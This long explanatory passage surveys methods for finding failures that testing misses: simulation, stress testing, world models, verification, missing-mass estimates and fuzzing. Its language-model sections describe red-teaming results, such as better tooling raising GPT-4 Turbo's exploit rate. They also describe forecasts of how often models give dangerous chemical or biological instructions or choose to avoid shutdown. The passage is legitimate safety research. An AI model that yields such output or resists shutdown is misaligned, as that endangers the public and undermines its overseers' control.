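The first model reads a description of the room, the robot and its safety requirements, then writes four scenes as lists of obstacles and tiles with their positions. The second model criticises the scenes and the first revises them. The robot then attempts each scene in a simulator. If it struggles, for instance by completing the task in no more than 45 of 50 attempts, the first model writes similar scenes. If it does well, the first model gets short descriptions of recent scenes and instructions to write something different.

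Hodge and colleagues generated 512 scenes in this way and another 512 with each of two random methods. The robot attempted every scene 50 times, for a total of 25,600 attempts per method. It succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts in the random scenes and did worse in the agents' scenes, with more collisions and longer routes. It had particular trouble in scenes with a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In one of these, the robot had 144 collisions and ran out of time in two of its 50 attempts. After the agents revised the scene to make it easier, collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 attempts.

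The comparison does not show how much of the difficulty came from clever design. The agents usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random methods also produced much emptier rooms. The robot had trained with only five movable obstacles, all of the smallest size, so crowded rooms would probably have been harder for it in any arrangement. A random method that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

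Some scenes may also have been unfair tests. The agents sometimes broke the limit of ten obstacles, and one of the two triggering conditions that Hodge and colleagues list is a tile whose approach is narrower than the robot. Such a scene can test whether the robot recognises that it is stuck, but failing to reach the tile is not the robot's fault. The robot had more extremely bad results in the agents' scenes than in the random ones, yet its typical reward was higher. Hodge and colleagues suspect that some revisions made difficult scenes too easy.

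The experiment supports only the conclusion that two fairly small language models can find scenes in which one simulated robot fails more often than in random scenes. Hodge and colleagues did not test a physical robot, moving obstacles or a second environment, and they did not compare the agents with human experts or with a conventional search program. They recommend using the agents alongside random tests, which covered the room more evenly.

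They also describe each failure as an unknown hazard that has become known. This is true of the particular arrangement, but a person had limited the agents' choices to the positions, sizes and angles of obstacles and the positions and numbers of tiles.

### Threat modelling and red teaming

Developers of language models also start from possible harms. In *threat modelling*, they list ways a model could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network. In *red teaming*, people or other models then try to make the system do something harmful. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, testers use a safer substitute, called a proxy task.

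Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a reassuring result depends on the assumptions that the developers considered every relevant threat, that the proxy task is a good substitute for the real one, and that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, but the assumptions matter even to readers who reject the proposal.

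The third assumption has failed in practice. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. The model is now old, but the example shows how much weak red teaming can underestimate a system.

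How complete a list of threats must be depends on who or what might cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, testers need to find only the threats that attackers could find, and testers may have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safeguards. They think it is much harder to justify a list of threats from an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might identify possibilities that people miss. They give the hypothetical example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify biological threats that human experts had missed.

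### How complete these analyses are

All these methods depend on what people or language models can imagine. A diagram, a balance sheet or a list of threats can prompt better questions, but it can't guarantee that anyone will think of the answers.

The evidence on how much hazard analyses miss is limited, and much of it comes from people who developed the methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson (2003) described one STPA analysis as "more comprehensive and complete" than a fault tree analysis of the same system. If these comparisons are fair, they show that STPA finds more causes than older methods, but not how many it misses. They also show that a careful analysis by an established method can miss many causes, which is a reason for caution about STPA as well.

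STPA is still changing. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) presents a different way to carry out the last step, finding causal scenarios, and reports that it has been tested for eight years. Experienced users therefore still saw room to improve this step, which turns an unsafe command into something a tester can build.

Planted faults give a more direct measure, because the researcher knows all of them. SMART missed 38% of the affected groups when there were three, even though the groups were obvious and all appeared in the data. That figure applies to one program and one simulated dataset, but similar trials could show how often human analysts miss such faults.

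Adding more analysts helps only if they think of different things. Hodge and colleagues suggest using several language models to increase the variety of scenes, but Rauba and colleagues found significant overlap between the failures that different models suggested. A cheaper model may therefore find many of the same failures, but a second model may also repeat much of the first one's output. A person with a different job, such as a police officer, may add more.

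## Simulation, automated search and mathematical proof

A hazard analysis may lead a developer to ask what a driverless car does when a van hides a traffic officer. If no recording shows this, a programmer can build the scene in a simulator, a program that calculates how a scene changes from moment to moment.

A *parameterised* simulator has adjustable numbers for details of the scene. Here they could set how long the van hides the officer, how fast the crossing traffic moves and how far away the nearest crossing vehicle is. Each set of values gives a different scenario, and the scenarios don't have to match recordings.

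The simulator also calculates the consequences of the car's own actions. It generates what the car's sensors would detect, the driving software chooses an action, and the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second, then repeats the cycle. Engineers call this *closed-loop* testing. Suppose the software lets the car roll forward at 1 metre per second whenever the officer is out of view, and crossing traffic passes 3 metres ahead. If the van hides the officer for two seconds, the car rolls 2 metres and can still stop in time. If the van hides the officer for four seconds, the car rolls 4 metres, into the path of the crossing traffic.

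Some driving benchmarks leave out this feedback. NAVSIM, for example, scores each driving plan separately. Its second version adds views from near the human driver's path, but *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that struggle with simple turns, points out that a model still never receives a view that its own plan produced. On another benchmark, nuPlan, tests with and without feedback rank driving software differently.

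The programmer still has to supply the officer, the van and the rules for how other drivers react. If the simulator has no setting for a second officer who gives a conflicting signal, no choice of values will produce one.

A simulator can also misrepresent what it does include. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests seven driving models on new scenarios and unfamiliar objects in the CARLA driving simulator, and reports widespread overfitting. The paper argues that robustness in CARLA is a prerequisite for robustness on real roads, but not proof of it. Calling it a prerequisite goes too far, because software trained on real camera images might fail on CARLA's artificial ones and still drive well on real roads.

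Running the same test in several simulators can help detect such problems. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three, and treats a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in all of them. This filters out many failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but all three could share a mistake, such as assuming that other drivers always brake in time. The rule would also discard a real failure on wet roads if only one simulator modelled wet roads correctly.

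### Searching for the most likely failure

Even a small simulator can produce too many scenarios to run. If any of ten events can happen at each of 50 moments, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences. *Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to search them for the most probable sequence that ends in failure.

The emphasis on probability matters because almost any system can fail under sufficiently strange conditions. An oncoming driver can always swerve into a car at the last moment, and finding that scenario tells its developers little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore define the aim as:

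maximise ∏ *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), provided that the sequence ends in failure

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the simulation at time *t*, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. The symbol ∏ means that the probabilities of all the disturbances are multiplied together. (For continuous quantities such as wind speed, *p* is a probability density.)

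The search program chooses the disturbances and learns from a reward:

- at each step before the end, it receives log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), which is higher for more probable disturbances
- if the run ends in failure, it receives a large fixed reward
- if the run ends without failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the program has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more probable one. For example, one crash might require a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001, while another requires five disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each. Their logarithms total about −6.9 and −11.5, so the first crash, which is 100 times as probable, earns a higher reward.

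Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The program searched 100 encounters, simulating up to 2,000 flights for each, and found a failure in 18.

This 18% is not a collision rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search program then picked the pilots' manoeuvres to cause a failure. In a separate evaluation of almost six million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for the older system.

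The sequences were more useful than the percentage. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction. In one, a pilot started to climb as instructed, but by then the aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. Other sequences were less realistic, because even the most probable failure from a given starting position can be very improbable. Some required a pilot to manoeuvre against an instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do.

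In the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed it, and Lee and colleagues could not tell which. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* how a search can miss a failure. A program rewarded for probable actions may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. In their simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, the Go-Explore algorithm found failures in scenarios where other learning methods had found none.

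A better search algorithm cannot find failures that the simulator rules out. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and usually three seconds after later ones. Their search could therefore never produce a pilot who follows a conflicting order from an air traffic controller. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which extended the method to cars, similarly left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work.

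The same approach can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor in parallel simulations and rewarded the program when only ACAS X failed. Developers can use this to look for problems that an update has introduced.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Thousands of less probable failure sequences may together be more likely than the most probable one, so finding that one is not enough to estimate the overall probability of failure. Ordinary random simulation can estimate it, but needs many runs. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs on average, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 runs will contain no failures.

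*Importance sampling* makes dangerous scenarios more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real use, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the simulator draws it. The estimate from *n* runs is:

*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ 1[failure] · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

The term 1[failure] is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) corrects for the difference between how often a scenario occurs in real use and in the simulation, so a scenario that is 100 times as common in the simulation gets a weight of 1/100.

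Suppose 10,000 runs produce 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.01. The weights add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs to be as precise.

The correction works because *q*(*x*) cancels out. The simulator draws scenario *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and then multiplies by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which leaves *p*(*x*). But nothing can cancel for a scenario that the simulator never draws. On average, the estimate equals:

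Σ *p*(*x*) · 1[failure], over only those scenarios where *q*(*x*) > 0

Suppose an officer directs traffic on one journey in 1,000, the car fails on half of those journeys, and the simulator gives officers zero probability. If the simulator's estimate is 0.0001, the true failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006, six times the estimate. The simulated runs are unchanged, and the standard error is still about 10%, because it reflects only chance variation among the scenarios the simulator can draw.

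The weights offer a partial check, because they should average 1 across all runs, including the successful ones, if the simulator can draw everything that has a probability in *p*. Here they would average 0.999, and random variation could easily hide the shortfall. If the developers also left officers out of *p*, the expected average would be exactly 1, and the check would not detect the omission.

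Giving a situation a very small probability is not much better than giving it zero. If the simulator draws an officer once in a million runs, 10,000 runs have a 1% chance of including one. If one did appear and the car failed, that failure would have a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 0.1. Drawing a tenth of the runs from *p* itself keeps every weight at 10 or below, but testers still need a reasonable estimate of how often officers direct traffic.

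### World models trained on other people's videos

A *generative world model* is a neural network that predicts what a car's sensors will show next, given what they showed before and what the car does. Driving software can therefore act inside a generated scene and receive the resulting sensor data. The model learns the contents of its scenes from data, whereas programmers have to build the contents of an ordinary simulator.

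Video-generating models are the strongest challenge to the claim that tests built from existing data cannot guarantee coverage of unseen scenarios. A tester who has never recorded a traffic officer might be able to generate a scene with one, using a model trained on a huge collection of other people's videos.

Waymo (2026) describes such a system in *The Waymo World Model*, published in February. Waymo adapted the system from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind. According to Waymo, Genie 3's broad training lets engineers explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The model generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can control the car's actions, arrange the road and other road users, or describe a scene in words.

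Waymo's account gives no figures on how often failures in these simulations match failures on real roads. Waymo published one simulated example, a flooded suburban cul-de-sac, about two months before the flooded-road incident that led to a recall. The model can generate a flood, but that does not show that anyone tested the right kind of flood or that the simulated water was realistic enough to expose the fault.

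General video may also contain too few accidents. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that routine events dominate naturally collected footage, and that adding more of it is not enough to teach a model about rare physical events such as collisions. Xiaomi's team added crashes from conventional simulators and clips from video generators, using prompts that combined different roads, weather, hazards and responses by the car. The model can learn how a crash unfolds only from these simulators, the generators and the collected footage.

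Some systems use a conventional simulator to control how traffic behaves. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a simulator called AlpaSim tracks the road and everyone on it, and the world model turns this information into camera images. A world model used this way can make a traffic officer look realistic, but the officer's actions come from the simulator.

### Whether the simulated failures are real

The most detailed evidence comes from robots that handle objects, because researchers can repeat the same task in the real world. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested a world model based on Google's video generator Veo against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a robot's control software accurately, but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

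The researchers also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. In one, the robot received the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the robot made the same mistakes. A world model can therefore reveal a real failure in a scene that nobody has recorded.

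These examples do not show how often that happens, because Choromanski and colleagues do not say how many simulated failures they tried to reproduce or how many attempts did not work. Google DeepMind developed both the world model and the robot software. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, examined failures more closely and found much weaker agreement. They ran the same robot software in seven world models and in a conventional simulator, the reference. Success rates in the best world model had a correlation of 0.60 with those in the simulator, compared with 0.94 between two sets of simulator runs. That model's correlation for the stage of the task at which the robot failed was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 between the two sets of simulator runs. A developer who relied on the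 model might try to improve the robot's grip when the real problem was how it put objects down.

The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change had a large effect on the success rate. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

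Across all the pairs, the models understated the effect in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). The choice of pairs explains part of this, because a model cannot overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But the errors were also large, averaging 46 to 72 percentage points depending on the model and the type of change, which makes a world model a poor way to find the conditions in which a robot stops being reliable.

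Those comparisons measure agreement with another simulator. Zhang and colleagues also tested a real humanoid robot, but on only two tasks. One world model, A2World, best showed how the types of failure differed between software versions when the robot swept up rubbish. Its correlation was negative (−0.21) when the robot collected clothes, so a model that is accurate for one task may mislead developers about another.

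World models often show a robot succeeding where it would have failed. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton, while the generated video shows it lifting the carton cleanly. A likely reason is that most training videos show successful attempts. The automated judges that score these videos can make the same kind of mistake. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judge detected that some objects fell apart when the robot touched them, but it also marked some videos as successful when almost nothing in them had changed.

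Developers have reduced these errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that extra training cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight versions of robot software in the same order as a conventional simulator, but their success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, which made them easier to rank than versions of similar quality. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) warns that a less optimistic model is not always more accurate, because it can become less optimistic by predicting failure more often, even for actions that succeed.

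Automated search can make a world model's errors a bigger problem. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that software optimised inside a world model may exploit the model's visual errors and false contacts. A search for failures could also exploit them and return mostly scenes in which the world model went wrong, so testers need to reproduce at least some of the results on real equipment.

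The robot that touched a person's hand shows that world models can let testers try scenarios they have not recorded. These models do not guarantee coverage, because nobody knows what share of possible scenarios a model can generate, or in what share of those it would correctly show the tested system's failures.

### Proving a property for every input

Simulation and search examine one scenario at a time, whereas *neural-network verification* can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The developer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the network's output must have for all of them. A program then tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

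Suppose a tiny network computes *y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), and the developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The program can first consider the two terms separately. Each is between 0 and 1, so *y* must be between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the limit of 1.5. The program then splits the range at zero. In each half, one term is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so *y* cannot exceed 1, which proves the property for every number in the range.

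Whether a proof covers an unfamiliar scenario depends on the set of inputs it applies to. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives *local robustness* as an example of a property that developers might want to prove. For local robustness, the set is a small region around one data point, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount per pixel.

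Even a small region contains an enormous number of images. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph can rise or fall by up to 2, there are as many as 5<sup>150,528</sup> versions. A proof would cover them all, but they look almost the same as the photograph. Proofs for all 1,000 street photographs would still not cover a traffic officer, because anything missing from the photographs is also missing from the regions around them. The proofs would not show that the network's answers are right either. If its answer for the original photograph is wrong, it will give the same wrong answer throughout the region.

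A property can instead apply to the whole input space, without being centred on a data point. This is easier for collision avoidance because a few numbers can describe the situation. Suppose a drone's network receives the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft, and the speeds of both. The developers could require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is less than a kilometre ahead and flying straight towards the drone. A proof would cover every speed and distance that meets this description, including combinations that no aircraft has flown. The competition includes a benchmark named after ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones.

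The proof covers only the situation in the specification, so it would not apply if there were a second aircraft or a faulty distance reading. A safe instruction at one moment also does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. To prove that, developers need to model how the drone moves and what the network tells it to do next. Some tools, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, but the proof then also depends on the model of the vehicle.

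Camera systems are harder to specify. To prove that a car always obeys traffic officers, developers would need a mathematical definition of every image in which an officer signals the car to stop. They could define this set as all the pictures an image generator produces from a certain range of codes, but the proof would then not cover any officer the generator cannot draw.

Network size is another limit. In many networks, each unit outputs either zero or its input, as in the tiny example. If a program cannot determine which applies to 50 of the units, it may have to check up to 2<sup>50</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. At a million cases per second, that would take more than 35 years. Current tools avoid this by ruling out many cases at once, but they can still run out of time.

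The 2025 competition allowed six hours in total for each benchmark, a set of related problems. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and gained nothing if it ran out of time. The organisers often did not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool produced an input that caused it. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification "an open problem". One competing tool, NNV, has a method that can handle larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

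### What each method assumes

Each of these methods can go beyond the tester's recordings, but each depends on something that the tester has to supply or trust.

| Method | What it can provide | What has to be right | How it could miss a traffic officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised simulation | The system's behaviour in chosen scenarios | The simulator | The programmer did not include officers |
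| Adaptive stress testing | A probable sequence that ends in failure | The simulator and the probabilities of disturbances | The search cannot add an officer |
| Importance sampling | An estimated failure rate | The simulator, the real-use probabilities and a sampling distribution that covers them | The sampler gives officers zero probability |
| Generative world model | Possible failures in scenes absent from the tester's data | What the model has learned about appearance and behaviour | Nobody asks for an officer, or the generated officer behaves wrongly |
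| Neural-network verification | Proof of a property for every input in a set | The specification, and any model of the vehicle | The specification does not cover officers |

Choosing between formal verification and simulation involves a trade-off between completeness and realism. Lee and colleagues point out that formal verification can prove that no violations occur anywhere in a mathematical model, but that the model often has to simplify the system. A simulator can run the complete software, but searching for failures in simulation cannot generally prove that none exist.

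The assumptions also need different checks. Developers can compare a sampling distribution with records of how often each condition occurs, though such records are of little help with events that have never happened. They can use a hazard analysis to look for omissions in a specification. To check a simulator, they need to repeat some of its scenarios in the real world, including ones the system passed. If the simulator wrongly shows the car waiting for a hidden officer, a tester who repeats only the failures will miss the mistake.

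## Estimating and containing what testing has missed

Developers cannot test a driverless car on a scenario that nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes estimate how often such scenarios will occur, and they can limit the damage when one does.

### Types seen only once

Suppose a company records 10,000 drives and labels each with its most unusual event, such as a burst water main or a loose horse, and 60 types of event appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next drive will bring a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of observations. Here it is 60/10,000, or 0.6%.

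Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out the idea while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It works because each recorded drive can be compared with the other 9,999. A drive's type is missing from the others only if it appears exactly once in the full collection, which is true of 60 drives. So 0.6% of the recorded drives are of a type that no other drive shares, and the next drive should be about as likely to be of a new type.

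The algebra agrees. If type *k* has probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, then after *n* drives:

expected probability of a new type = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>

expected Good–Turing estimate = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

Only the exponents differ, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points here. Chance variation matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) derives a formula that calculates the typical error using the numbers of types seen once and twice. If 20 types appeared exactly twice, the typical error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

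All this assumes independent observations. Suppose the company replaces each drive with 20 altered copies that keep its type. It now has 200,000 observations, and every type appears at least 20 times. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero, although the copies add no information about the road.

*NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, explains that the Good–Turing estimate applies to the process that generated the samples. Here that process is a program that copies recorded drives and can't produce a new type, so the estimate is correct for the program but doesn't apply to the road. Counting each group of 20 copies as one drive restores the figure of 0.6%.

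Even if the drives are independent, the result depends on how finely the company sorts events, as with the situation categories described earlier. The result also doesn't show whether the car would handle a new type of event safely.

The estimate is also unreliable when the unseen share is very small. Suppose a thousand kinds of event each occur once in 10 million drives, and all other events are common. Together the rare ones occur once in 10,000 drives, but there is a 37% chance that 10,000 drives include none of them, which makes the estimate zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about how common the types are, no method can reliably estimate the unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value. An error of one in 10,000 is tiny in absolute terms, but it matters a great deal if each event could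 kill someone.

### Software bugs as undiscovered species

Ecologists use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much a wildlife survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", applies it to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software. Each input is like an animal caught in the survey, and the path it takes through the code is like the animal's species.

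Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which many web browsers use to open images. AFL makes its inputs by altering seed files at random, so this was a data-driven stress test of ordinary software. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had come up exactly once. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimated probability of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was about 0.8 in a million, and AFL had found no crashes.

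Böhme counts an input that crashes the program as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing. So any newly discovered crash is a new species, and the probability of finding a new species is an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new vulnerability. Engineers can use this limit to decide when to stop testing. AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which is a poor guide because it can change by a factor of up to 10,000 several times a minute.

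Böhme also estimated, less successfully, how many paths AFL would find if it ran forever. The estimate after 24 hours was that AFL had found 97.9% of them, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392.

The most important condition, given in a footnote, is that the claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its seed files and permitted alterations, which is the reachable set. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) likewise point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. In security, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate therefore covers an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer, but an attacker with a better fuzzer might quickly find a flaw that the tester could never have reached.

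Later research found that the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Many fuzzers adapt as they run by keeping the inputs that reach new code and altering them further, so the probability of finding a particular error rises during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that risk estimates designed for fuzzers that don't adapt are far too low for those that do. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

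*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found the opposite error for fuzzers that don't adapt. The error arises when the estimate counts pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can run hundreds of new pieces at once. In the paper's example, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of pieces that only one input has run from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%.

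Across eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of Good–Turing's. With adaptive fuzzers, the new estimates were still about 30 times too high on average, while an existing method was at least 100 times too low for every program. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but one that is too low can lead a company to release unsafe software.

### How much a perfect record proves

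The Good–Turing estimate measures how often something new will appear, whereas developers usually also want a limit on how often the system will fail. If a system has probability *p* of failing each test, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

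Under the *rule of three*, the upper bound on a system's failure rate after 3,000 tests without a failure is about 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Now suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 variants of each of 100 seeds, and the system always treats variants of the same seed alike. Once it has passed one variant, the other 29 add no information. The tester effectively has 100 tests, so the upper bound is about 3%, or 30 times as high.

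In practice, variants usually agree only some of the time. For example, rotating photographs changed some of the decisions made by Young and colleagues' skin cancer classifiers but not others. A common approximation of the equivalent number of independent tests is the total number of tests divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per seed and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.7%.

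The tester can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because variants that all pass always agree, and has to use other tests in which some variants failed. The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases the tester sampled, so a bound from 3,000 foggy photographs doesn't cover failures involving traffic officers.

Sampling real drives reveals little about how a car handles rare situations. If an officer directs traffic on one drive in 1,000, then 3,000 drives will include about three with an officer. If the car completes all 3,000 without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% overall but 63% for drives with an officer.

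### Miles needed to demonstrate safety

Showing that deaths are rare enough takes an enormous number of tests. Suppose the target is no more than one death per 100 million miles (160 million km), roughly the rate on American roads. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars that each drove 200 miles a day would take about four years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

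Kalra and Paddock examined this problem in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) cites the study for the conclusion that it is impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone. The evidence may also become outdated before the company has finished collecting it, because the 300 million miles apply only to the software that drove them. After a major update, the company has to either argue that the old miles still count or start again.

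The miles must also resemble future driving. A company could cover 300 million miles more quickly on empty desert roads, but it would learn little about driving through city junctions.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models have a similar problem of scale, because developers may test a chatbot on a thousand queries before it answers billions. A model may also refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a single refusal proves little. To get more information from each test query, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour.

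Small probabilities add up. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the probability of at least one harmful answer to *n* queries is:

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

A million queries with a one-in-a-million probability each have about a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

A few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues found that as a sample grows, its worst queries become predictably more likely to elicit harmful output. Each tenfold increase in sample size multiplies the logarithm of that probability by about the same factor.

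For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−3</sup>. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, which is ¾ of its earlier value. Multiplying by ¾ again gives 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000, and once more gives about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. These exponents would mean probabilities of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50, although no query in the original test exceeded 1 in 1,000. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest results in the test.

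The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

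A tenfold error is large, but an estimate that far off can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase, which takes much less compute than generating and checking many complete answers. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Importance sampling, described earlier, might reduce the compute such tests need. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which newer ones have replaced.

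The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model different jobs and personalities. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions, such as whether to avoid being shut down. The average error in the highest forecast probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 14 points.

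*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related approach to calculate the probability that at least one future query will exceed a chosen risk level. If a share *q* of queries exceeds that level, the probability that at least one of *n* new queries will do so is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. A forecast can therefore predict that someone will eventually find an unusually effective version of a familiar trick, but not how well the model will resist a new kind of trick.

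### Estimating performance during operation

Developers can update their estimates with new data once a system is in use, or while it runs alongside a human driver who remains in control. In *shadow mode*, a component processes real sensor data, but its decisions have no effect on the vehicle. CUBICS, a method from Herd and colleagues, is designed to use such data. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate estimate for each.

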